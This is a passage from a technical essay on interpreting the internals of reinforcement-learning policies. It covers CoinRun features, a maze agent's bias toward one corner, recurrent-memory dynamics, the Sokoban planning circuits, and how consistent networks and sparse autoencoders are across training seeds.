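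The other convolutional layers were much harder to interpret. The readable layer represents objects and their locations, which the game randomises. CoinRun has only a few visual patterns, and earlier layers seemed to memorise combinations of colours. Its rules are also simple, and later layers seemed to mix combinations of objects. The researchers therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. Without that variation, a network can succeed by memorising, without learning features that generalise.

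To test this, they varied the number of training levels across seven values and trained two networks at each value. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's eight main features were interpretable. The table shows averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
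| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the difference did not show in training performance. The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasts, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

The trend is clear, but it rests on subjective judgements. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

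Another result suggests that variety helps only when the task makes the network use it. A common way to visualise a neuron is to generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible. This works well for image classifiers, but for the CoinRun network it produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. Retraining on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics didn't help. The researchers think the game is so visually easy that the network can rely on detecting small arrangements of pixels, and that these detectors work in the game but respond unpredictably to other images.

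A simple visual task can therefore make a network harder to read. A robot that always works at the same table, under the same lights, may learn shortcuts that don't match any feature a person would name. A simulator can easily vary the objects and lighting, but the CoinRun results suggest that this makes the network easier to read only if the variation affects which action is best.

It isn't clear whether SAEs would help with encoders like this one. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained one on a small network that plays Ms. Pacman, but on its last hidden layer rather than its convolutional layers. About 80% of the SAE's features never became active in testing, and the paper describes only two of the rest.

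### Finding the cheese but heading for the corner

The maze-solving network is a useful second case because the walls varied freely during its training but the cheese's location hardly changed. Mini and colleagues mainly studied one of 15 networks that earlier researchers had trained on 100,000 random mazes each. In that network's training mazes, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

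Editing the eleven channels that track the cheese gives only uneven control over the agent. According to the researchers' summary of the paper, the farther a square is from the path to the top right corner, the harder it is to send the agent there.

Later layers may explain why. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a student project on the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer indicate a direction to move. These directions lead to the cheese when it is in its usual region, but often point to the top right corner when it is elsewhere. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) also found a bias toward that corner in a maze-solving network, even when the maze had no goal.

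So the network can register where the cheese is and still send the agent somewhere else. The convolutional design probably contributes to this. A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so a cheese detector learned in one corner also works in the others. But training gave the network little reason to choose routes by the cheese's location, because "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" nearly always required the same moves. The other 14 networks would allow a direct test, since the region where the cheese could appear during training varied in size among them. If the diversity hypothesis applies here, the direction channels should follow the cheese more reliably in networks trained with larger regions.

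### Is vision a separate module?

If vision is what makes a policy hard to read, researchers could study the rest separately. A state-based policy makes this easy because it receives positions directly. The findings would apply to a robot with cameras if its network first recovers the same positions and then uses them in the same way.

The two game-playing networks partly support this idea. Both have a layer where researchers can read the locations of objects, and editing that layer changes behaviour. Engineers can also encourage such a division. Hilton and colleagues reduced the number of convolutional layers from 12 in the design they started from to five. This concentrated the object features in a single layer, rather than spreading them over several and mixing them with less readable features.

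But neither network cleanly separates vision from the rest of the policy. The maze network's last convolutional layer already contains directions to move, so its image-processing layers also do part of the planning. In CoinRun, information about saws reaches the later layers by more than one route. Replacing the readable object features with exact positions would leave the other routes in place.

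Pixel-based policies also make mistakes that can't occur in a state-based policy, which receives the coordinates of objects directly. Studying a state-based policy therefore can't explain these mistakes. One CoinRun agent hit a saw because an enemy had briefly hidden it from view. In another episode, the network's estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because it mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin.

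Findings about balance or the timing of steps seem more likely to hold for policies that use cameras, because a robot measures its joints directly with or without a camera. Findings about reaching for objects are less certain to hold. In the MolmoBot study, probes read the target object's position less accurately than the gripper's. If the policy's own estimate of the object's position is also imprecise, it may have to learn ways of correcting its reach that a policy given exact coordinates doesn't need. Researchers could check by training a state-based and a pixel-based policy on the same simulated task, finding a feature that controls the reach in the first, and testing whether the matching edit has the same effect in the second.

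## Can the memory of a recurrent policy be explained?

The HalfCheetah policy has no memory. Its torques depend only on the current state, so a researcher can explain one decision without knowing what came before it. A robot that climbs stairs without cameras, like the ones Pan and colleagues trained, has to combine what its legs have met over many steps. A recurrent policy does this with a memory vector h, which it updates at every step from the old memory and the new observation x:

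h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)

The next action depends on this memory, and the action affects what the policy observes next.

### One set of weights, many steps

Circuit analysis looks for parts with stable jobs, and recurrent networks often lack them. Take a network with two units, a and b. At each step, a takes the previous value of b and adds the new input, while b takes the previous value of a:

a_t = b_{t−1} + x_t

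b_t = a_{t−1}

Writing out the steps one after another, which researchers call unrolling, shows what each unit contains if both start at zero.

| Step | Unit a | Unit b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 0 |
| 2 | x₂ | x₁ |
| 3 | x₁ + x₃ | x₂ |
| 4 | x₂ + x₄ | x₁ + x₃ |

The first input moves from unit a to unit b and back, so what each unit stores depends on the step. Disabling unit a at step 2 erases only x₂, but disabling it for the whole run erases every input, because they all enter through it. A researcher who ran only the second test would learn that unit a matters, but not what it stores at each step.

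Weights have the same problem. A weight in a feedforward network connects two particular stages of the computation, but a recurrent weight acts at every step, so deleting it can simultaneously disturb how the network stores, keeps and reads out information. The number of routes between units also grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a fully connected recurrent layer of 256 units, about 5 × 10²¹ routes lead from one unit to another ten steps later. Even small networks can be hard to understand, as ARC found with its 432-parameter recurrent network.

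The two-unit network has a simple explanation in terms of combinations of its units. The sum a + b is the running total of all inputs so far. At every step, the network flips the sign of the difference a − b and then adds the new input. Both rules hold throughout, although the contents of the individual units keep changing.

Neuroscientists who study movement have made a similar shift. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review by Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), describes how researchers first tried to match single neurons in the motor cortex to muscle activity or limb movement. The neurons responded to varied mixtures of movement and time, so researchers began to study how the activity of the whole population changes. The review adds that it is less obvious what such a system computes.

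### Fixed points and eigenvalues

The standard way to analyse a recurrent network as a dynamical system comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013). It starts by looking for fixed points, memory states that stay the same from one step to the next when the input is constant. The quantity

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the memory changes slowly. Researchers take many memory states from recorded episodes, hold x at a typical value, and use gradient descent to move each state until q is close to zero.

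They then ask what happens to memory states near each fixed point. If the memory is displaced by a small amount δ, the displacement after one step is approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of slopes ∂F/∂h at the fixed point. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, J only multiplies the displacement by a number λ, the eigenvalue. Its size shows what the network does with information stored along that direction:

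- If λ is between 0 and 1, the information fades. At 0.9, half of it is gone after about seven steps.
- If λ is close to 1, the information persists, so the direction can store a continuous quantity such as distance travelled.
- If λ is greater than 1, small differences grow and push the memory toward some other state.
- A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the memory rotate. A rotation of 18° per step completes a cycle every 20 steps.

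In the two-unit network, the eigenvalues are 1, for the running total, and −1, for the alternating difference.

A single unit is enough to show how a network can remember a yes-or-no fact. Suppose that its update is

h′ = tanh(2h + x)

and that x is normally zero. The equation h = tanh(2h) has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.96. The slope of the update at a fixed point is 2(1 − h²). At 0 the slope is 2, so a memory of 0.01 becomes about 0.02, then 0.04, and keeps moving away. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so five-sixths of any small disturbance disappears in one step. The unit therefore settles at one of two values and stores one bit.

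The analysis also predicts what is needed to change that bit. In the table, the unit starts at −0.96 and receives an input for one step.

| Steps after the input arrives | Input of 1.5 | Input of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| 2 | −0.66 | 0.78 |
| 3 | −0.86 | 0.92 |
| 4 | −0.94 | 0.95 |

The weaker input moves the memory more than halfway to zero, but the memory returns. The stronger one pushes it past the unstable point at 0, and it settles on the other side. A one-step input must exceed about 1.92 to flip the bit. A much weaker input can also flip the bit if it lasts, because any constant input above about 0.53 removes the negative fixed point.

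A walking robot's observations never stay constant, so a fixed point at one value of x may not matter in practice. If the observations repeat every T steps, researchers can instead treat the T applications of F in each cycle as one combined update. A fixed point of that update is a memory state that recurs once per cycle, and the memory traces a closed loop as it leaves and returns to that state. If nearby states converge to the loop, it is called a stable limit cycle.

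### Loops in mazes and games

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such loops in agents that navigate mazes and play Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. They tested plain recurrent networks (RNNs), GRUs (which have learned gates that control how much of the memory to overwrite) and Mamba, a newer design. Each maze was a 10 × 10 grid, and the agent saw only the 3 × 3 squares around it. Each time the agent reached the goal, the researchers returned it to the start of the same maze but left its memory intact, so it could use what it had learned on earlier attempts.

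After a few attempts, the agents repeated the same route, and their memory traced a closed loop. This happened with all three kinds of network and two training methods. After a full cycle, the memory typically returned to within about 0.00001 of its starting point, so the loops were not artefacts of plotting many dimensions on a plane.

To test stability, the researchers ran pairs of episodes that differed by a tiny disturbance. If δ₀ is the initial difference and δ_K the difference K steps later, their measure is approximately

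λ = (1/K) log(δ_K / δ₀)

Here λ is the rate at which the difference grows rather than an eigenvalue, so it is negative when the difference shrinks (contraction). Over 1,000 steps, λ was mostly negative for trained networks and positive for randomly initialised ones. The paper shows this comparison for a GRU in mazes and for a GRU and a Mamba network in the game Jumper. The contrast depends partly on the size of the random weights, since small enough weights make any such network contract. For example, the unit h′ = tanh(0.5h) always returns to zero.

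Episode resets help produce the loops. Once an agent has settled on a route, it receives the same series of observations after each reset. Li and colleagues prove that a contracting network with a repeating input must converge to a loop. Suppose each step shrinks the difference between any two memory states to at most 90% of its previous size. After a 50-step cycle, at most about 0.5% of the difference remains, so all starting states end up on the same path. A closed loop is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything specific.

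The researchers argue that the resets alone don't explain the loops. They fed a trained network the same recorded series of observations, starting it from each of 100,000 random memory states. Many of these runs settled into stable loops, but most of the loops produced the wrong actions, which in a real episode would have changed the observations and broken the loop. Only a few isolated groups of loops produced the actions needed to sustain them.

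The paper also reports that similar routes have similar loops, but it represents each loop by its centre, so this result concerns the average memory state, not the loop's shape. The researchers used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in the route data and one in the memory data, along which the two vary together as closely as possible. The correlations stayed above 0.7 for ten pairs, whereas in a random network forced to produce the same actions they fell rapidly after three.

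An intervention gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave agents memory states from the loop for the best route, keeping only the directions that matched the routes most closely and randomising the rest. The agents typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. Randomising only the matched directions removed the benefit. Those directions therefore contain information that the agent uses to find its way, although the experiment doesn't show how the weights turn that information into moves.

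The results were less clean in Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies, projectiles or fish move independently of the agent, and a disturbed memory sometimes took much longer to settle. The study tested no motor-control tasks, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that policies for continuous control, or for tasks without episodes, might rely on fixed points or chaotic activity instead. A walking robot's gait repeats its inputs even without resets, so loops in its policy's memory would be no more informative.

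### Memory in simulated bodies

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated rat and studied recurrent networks that control it. The rat has 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on its head, and sensors for its joints and paws. A single network learned to run over gaps, collect orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and tap an orb twice with a forepaw, 0.8 seconds apart. It received no task label, so it had to identify the task from the camera image.

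The network had two recurrent parts, both made of LSTMs, which are gated networks like GRUs. The core learned to predict future reward and passed its output to the policy part, which chose the movements. Activity in the core typically changed over 1 to 10 seconds, and activity in the policy part over less than a second. Activity patterns in the policy part were also more similar across tasks than those in the core, as if the network reused the same movements for different goals. Much of this division follows from the design, since the researchers trained the two parts for different purposes.

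During the interval between taps, different units reached their peak activity one after another, covering the whole interval, which resembles a clock. The activity also rotated, and the fastest rotation in the policy part followed the phase of running. But jPCA, the method used to find the rotations, searches specifically for planes in which activity rotates, and these results are correlations. Showing that the sequence times the second tap would require slowing the sequence down and checking whether the tap comes late.

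Merel and colleagues intervened on the units in two trained copies of the network. They picked units whose activity changed most during a spinning jump toward an orb and held them at their average values. Doing this to 64 units in the last policy layer disrupted the jump. Doing it to core units left the jump intact, but the rat sometimes missed the orb. They then tried to trigger a movement by imposing the average activity recorded during that movement. This sometimes made the rat spin, depending on its posture and what it was already doing, and it worked more reliably in layers closer to the motor output. Activating the core occasionally made the rat dash instead.

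These tests support the claim that the core influences where the rat goes and the policy part influences how it moves, but they don't explain how either part stores information over time. Replaying a recorded pattern can trigger a spin even if nobody knows which weights normally produce that pattern.

In later work, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues trained networks to make the simulated body imitate recordings of real rats (*A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, 2024). Each network received the rat's movements over the next fraction of a second and had to find the joint torques that would reproduce them. Networks with recurrent memory imitated the rats best. The networks' activations predicted the activity of neurons in two movement-related areas of the real rats' brains better than any measured feature of the rats' movement, such as joint angles or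 forces. A 2025 *Author Correction* raised the number of recorded neurons from 2,092 to 3,831 after the researchers fixed a software error, but left the conclusions unchanged.

This is evidence that the brain areas compute something similar to the network, but it doesn't show how the network works. Aldarondo and colleagues also intervened on the network, which adds random variation to its internal code, more in some directions than in others. When they made the variation equal in all directions, the network imitated less well and failed more often. But they used a version without recurrent memory for this experiment, to avoid effects that carry over from one moment to the next, and the study left the memory unexplained.

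The evidence on legged robots is similar. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert found loops, separated by speed, in the memory of a walking agent. These look much like the ellipses stacked by speed that Almani and colleagues describe in motor cortex activity when monkeys make cyclic limb movements. But a resemblance between two sets of recordings doesn't show whether the direction that separates the agent's loops controls its speed. To test that, a researcher could push the agent's memory along that direction and measure whether the agent walks faster.

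### A planner traced to its weights

The best example of recurrent memory that circuit analysis can explain is in a network that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets but can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square. All three layers run three times before each move.

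Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network of this design. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Probes given only the 32 numbers stored at that square did far better than probes given the game board. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the plan the probes decoded became more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues had found that such networks sometimes pause without being made to, and that their plans change more quickly during these pauses.

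To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them the agent had to choose where to walk, and in the other half where to push a box. They added the probes' directions to the agent's memory to mark the short route as unused and the long one as planned. The agent then walked the long way in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% when they added random directions of similar size. It pushed the box the long way in 56–81% of cases. From the way the plans developed, they concluded that the network searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, but they did not trace how the weights carry out this search.

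Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filled much of that gap in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 59 that store paths. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value on a square means a box there will go right. Some channels store moves in roughly the next ten steps and others store later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions.

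The recurrent weights are small filters, or kernels, that act in the same way on every square. The network builds a plan with them in four stages:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent mark the first few squares of possible paths.
2. Kernels extend each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Kernels for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so the network prefers straight paths.
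3. Walls produce negative values. The same kernels carry these values back along a blocked path and erase it, so another path can take over.
4. Where two short-term directions compete for a square, each strengthens itself and suppresses the other until one wins.

The fourth stage works much like the one-unit memory. A connection from a channel to itself keeps the current choice active, and negative connections between channels suppress the alternatives. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good paths, both paths stayed active.

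They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different move. The table shows how often this worked, with the earlier probes for comparison.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that broadcast the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Channels for box paths | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent paths | 53.2% |
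| Probe directions for box paths | 82.5% |
| Probe directions for agent paths | 20.7% |

The score for agent paths is lower partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The explanation also predicted behaviour that the network had not been trained to show. If the explanation is right, short routes usually win only because they connect first, so the network does not need to measure their length. The researchers started the network with two partial paths in its memory, both two squares from completion, and it chose the one that was 13 squares long over the one that was 7. They also noticed that plans fade as they get longer, which suggested why the network fails on large boards. When they multiplied its recurrent weights by 1.2, it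 could solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, whereas before it had failed on all those above 15 × 15. Larger multipliers could make the plan chaotic.

The account is still incomplete. Of the 96 channels, 21 have no clear meaning. The researchers also tried to predict each channel's values from the objects on the board and the agent's later moves. For the box-path channels, the predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual values, so they explained about 44% of the variance. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because the method leaves out plans that the network is still forming or has rejected.

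Taufeeque and colleagues also made channels forget everything from earlier steps while still responding to the current board. This reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when done to the other 37. So the path channels do most of the long-term planning, but the others contribute to it. The researchers cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. A strict test of how much of the network's behavior the explanation covers would be to write the four stages as an ordinary program and check whether it solves the same levels and makes the same mistakes.

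Sokoban is also unusually well suited to this kind of analysis. Each part of the memory corresponds to a location on the board, and there are only four directions to label. The whole board is visible at every step, so the network uses its memory mainly for planning and doesn't have to store anything that has gone out of sight. A stair-climbing robot has to remember terrain that it can't see, usually in a vector whose entries have no natural positions. The Sokoban result therefore shows that recurrence alone doesn't make a network unreadable, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the memory of a walking policy would divide up as neatly.

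### Dynamics or circuits

Researchers learn different things from fixed points and loops than from circuits. If they know that a walking policy's memory contracts toward a loop, they can estimate how quickly it recovers from a disturbance. If they find two stable states, they know that the memory can store a choice between two options, and they can use the unstable point between those states to work out how large a push would change the choice. For a robot that must not fall over, these may be the most important things to know. These properties depend on the body as well as the network, so researchers have to analyse both together, as Li and colleagues did with their agents and mazes.

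None of this shows what the stored choice means, which observation caused it, or which weights an engineer should change to prevent a mistake. In the Sokoban network, a purely dynamical analysis might find that the memory settles into a stable state before each move, but it would not show that negative values spread back along a path from a wall. Finding that required labeling the channels and examining the kernels closely.

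The two kinds of explanation can support each other. In the one-unit network, the weight of 2 explains why there are two stable states, and those states show what the weight is for. In larger networks, a researcher can use the dynamics to find the few directions that matter, then trace the weights that act on them. So far, studies of simulated bodies have mostly stopped after finding the directions.

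### When a transformer reads its own output

Recurrence distinguishes control networks from language models less than it appears to. A transformer produces one token, adds it to its input and runs again with the same weights. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of how neural networks carry information over time, notes that a transformer can be interpreted as recurrent when generating output. Its state is the text so far and the vectors it has stored for each token.

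An attribution graph explains the choice of one token. In a 1,000-token answer, an early feature can influence the end through hundreds of tokens written in between, just as an early memory state can influence a robot through hundreds of actions. Small changes can make two runs diverge, as Aghzal and colleagues found with their web agent.

The transformer's memory is still easier to examine. It keeps a separate entry for each token and doesn't overwrite old entries, whereas a recurrent policy has to fit everything into a vector of fixed size. A researcher can block later tokens from reading one entry and see what changes, or edit a word in the model's own text and let it continue. In a recurrent policy, replacing h changes everything the policy remembers, so a researcher who wants to change one fact must already know which direction stores it. But a transformer's state grows with every token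 and never returns exactly to an earlier value, so the search for fixed points doesn't apply to it directly.

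## Does retraining from many seeds make explanations more reliable?

Mechanistic studies usually explain one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels of a single Sokoban network, and Yasui and colleagues based their proposed branching rule on a single running policy. Training starts from random weights, so retraining might produce a network that plans or moves differently. If a small policy trains in minutes, a researcher can train a hundred copies, test the explanation on each, and then vary one factor at a time, such as the width of the network or the roughness of the ground. Hilton and colleagues did something similar for CoinRun, but with only two networks at each of seven settings.

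### What a hundred copies cost

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot to follow speed commands on rough ground. The robot reached their target accuracy after 2.5 minutes of training on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.77 minutes on four. These times exclude start-up and compilation, which take 20 seconds to three minutes. Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, needed 3.4 minutes on one gaming card to train the same robot to imitate 40 recorded motions. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) uses more conventional reinforcement learning and takes 15 minutes on the same type of card.

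Language models take far longer to train. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives training times for small models, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) for one with 6.9 billion parameters, and *Olmo 3* (2025) for one with 32 billion. The processors differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Network | Processor time for one run | For 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walker, fastest method | 2.5 minutes | 4 hours |
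| Humanoid walker, conventional method | 15 minutes | 25 hours |
| Language model, 14 million parameters | 320 hours | 32,000 hours |
| Language model, 410 million parameters | 2,730 hours | 273,000 hours |
| Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | 20,000 hours | 2 million hours |
| Language model, 32 billion parameters | 1.4 million hours | 140 million hours |

One run of the 6.9-billion-parameter model costs about $35,000, and one of the 32-billion-parameter model about $2.75 million.

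Public collections of trained models narrow the gap, because researchers can download the models instead of training them. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added enough training runs to give ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 snapshots from each run. An earlier collection, MultiBERTs, has one BERT model trained from 25 seeds. But the models in these collections are far smaller than current commercial models, and a researcher who wants to vary something other than the seed still has to pay for the training.

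The number of seeds matters when a different mechanism is uncommon. If one training run in ten leads to it, there is a 35% chance that none of ten seeds will produce it. With a hundred seeds, the chance is about 0.003%.

Retraining from many seeds takes little compute for small policies. Researchers who repeat only the robot training of a vision-language-action model (VLA) get copies that share what the model learned in pretraining, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between policies trained separately from scratch.

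### What it means for two networks to agree

Comparing weights directly is misleading, even for a tiny network. Take a policy with two ReLU units that turns the body's tilt θ into a torque:

τ = v₁ ReLU(w₁θ) + v₂ ReLU(w₂θ)

| Version | w₁, v₁ | w₂, v₂ | Torque at θ = 1 | Torque at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −3 | −1, 5 | −6 | 5 |
| Units swapped | −1, 5 | 2, −3 | −6 | 5 |
| First unit rescaled | 20, −0.3 | −1, 5 | −6 | 5 |
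| Average of the first two versions | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three versions of the controller compute the same torque for every tilt, but averaging the weights of two of them produces a controller that doesn't work. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that swapping units leaves the output unchanged in any network of this type, while rescaling does so only with ReLU. A policy with two hidden layers of 64 units each has about 10¹⁷⁸ equivalent orderings of its units.

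Researchers therefore match the units before comparing the weights. For two recurrent networks with weight matrices W and W′, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the distance

d(W, W′) = min_P ‖W − PᵀW′P‖

where P runs over all reorderings of the units.

Networks with different weights may still have the same features, if they represent the same properties along different directions. They may also have the same dynamics, if their memory states settle, switch and rotate in the same way. Or they may only behave alike, which needs a careful definition because models with similar accuracy can give different answers. PolyPythias models of the same size had similar accuracy, apart from two runs with sudden jumps in training loss. But on two sets of multiple-choice questions, their agreement on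 individual answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarly, two robot policies could earn the same reward but respond differently to a push.

### Where separate runs converge

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, using 96 designs with 30 seeds each. The designs differed in architecture, activation function, size and regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

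In one task, the network received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to report the latest pulse on each. A typical network stored the eight possible answers as stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube, with unstable fixed points between them that directed the network's state from one answer to another.

To compare networks, the researchers reduced each one to a graph whose nodes were the network's fixed points. Each connection gave the probability that the memory, after a small displacement from one fixed point, would end up at another. These graphs were very similar across architectures, but the networks' geometry differed. By a measure based on canonical correlation analysis, networks resembled others of the same architecture more than those of different architectures. Sometimes a trained network even resembled an untrained one of its own architecture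 more than a trained one of another.

An explanation based on fixed points would therefore have transferred between these networks, while one based on the exact shape of the activity might not have. However, the researchers excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These made up less than 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to have solved the task differently.

Whether retrained networks converge on the same solution also depends on the task. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions to several tasks, and these solutions fell into a handful of classes. Networks that learned to switch between rhythms in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also developed several different internal structures, though the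 group of units responsible for one of the rhythms stayed largely separate in most runs.

Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 networks, 50 from different seeds in each condition, to look for the causes of such differences. To compare dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state from its current one, then rotated one network's rule to match another's as closely as possible. For behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied when trials or delays were twice as long as in training. The table shows how each change affected the similarity between seeds.

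| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Training reshapes internal features more | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

As tasks get harder, networks can become more alike in their dynamics while their weights move further apart. Whether the networks seem more or less consistent therefore depends on which of the two a researcher compares.

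The study also shows that changing one setting can change more than one cause. In ordinary networks, extra width also makes training change the features less, which can make the dynamics less alike. Huang and colleagues had to rescale the weights and the learning rate with width to separate the effect of width from the effect of weaker feature learning.

These experiments used supervised learning on short memory and timing tasks, and every network received the same kind of data. In reinforcement learning, an agent's early choices affect what it sees later, so small initial differences can grow, as in the superposition traps that Shi and colleagues studied. The humanoids that Mania and colleagues trained from 100 seeds moved so differently that researchers should group such policies by gait before comparing their mechanisms.

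### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Agreement between seeds can come from the training method instead of the task. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, using ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. On every task, all 40 learned the solution that earlier studies had reported.

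The researchers then trained another network with an extra term in the loss:

L′ = L + λS

L is the error on the task. S measures how well weighted sums of the new network's activations predict an ordinary network's activations, excluding the part that directly produces the output. The new network therefore had to solve the task with activity unlike the ordinary network's. Repeating the procedure produced a second alternative that differed from both earlier networks.

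On the three-channel memory task, the first alternative had no stable fixed points for the eight answers. Its activity kept oscillating, yet its outputs were nearly correct. On another task, which required remembering an angle, ordinary networks stored the angle as a stationary point on a ring, whereas in the first alternative the stored angle kept rotating. That network did worse than ordinary ones when the delay was short but better when the delay was long and the input noisy, so its solution was different from the usual one.

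Training from a hundred ordinary seeds would probably have produced none of these networks. Agreement among the networks it did produce would have shown what this kind of training tends to find, but not what the task requires.

Two different mechanisms can do the same job. Suppose a network has to repeat a number three steps after receiving it. One unit can hold the number through a connection of strength 1 to itself. Four units in a chain can also do it, with each passing its value to the next until the number reaches the last unit at step 3. Setting the first unit to zero at step 1 erases the number in the one-unit network but has no effect in the chain, because the number has already moved to the second unit.

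Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analysed a continuous version of this task. With input weights b, recurrent weights W, output weights c and a delay of τ, a linear network solves it whenever

cᵀ e^{(W − I)τ} b = 1

A network of 64 units has 4,224 weights in W, b and c, and this is the only equation they must satisfy. The paper shows that gradient descent from small initial weights leads to one simple solution, in which a single direction of activity holds the number. Solutions that minimise total activity instead resemble a chain, need larger weights and are more sensitive to noise. In these networks, the directions with the most variance are not the ones that most affect the output, so a plot of the largest patterns of activity would hide much of the mechanism.

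How much this matters depends on the researcher's question. An engineer who always trains walkers with the same method needs an explanation that holds for the policies this method produces, and training from many seeds can test that. Someone who claims that any network must solve balance in a certain way needs to search for exceptions, as Qian and Pehlevan did.

### The tool has a seed too

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on each of two policies, and only 40% of the SAEs' features match. The policies may differ, but the SAEs may also have split identical activations into different features.

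Paulo and Belrose measured this second source of variation. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both produced that pairing and each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

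Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had clear descriptions, so any single SAE probably misses features that a person would find meaningful. SAEs trained with the L1 penalty were more consistent than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active.

The unmatched features may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature has little effect on its own. Groups of unstable features often reflect a low-dimensional subspace that recurs across seeds. This is to be expected if different SAEs tile the same circle at different places, because the plane of the circle would recur even though the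 individual features would not.

Features that point in the same direction can still have different effects, because they may be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature found by one SAE, restored it, and then removed the matching feature found by another SAE. If δ and δ′ are the resulting changes in the encoder's output, the error is

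ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over the test images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first.

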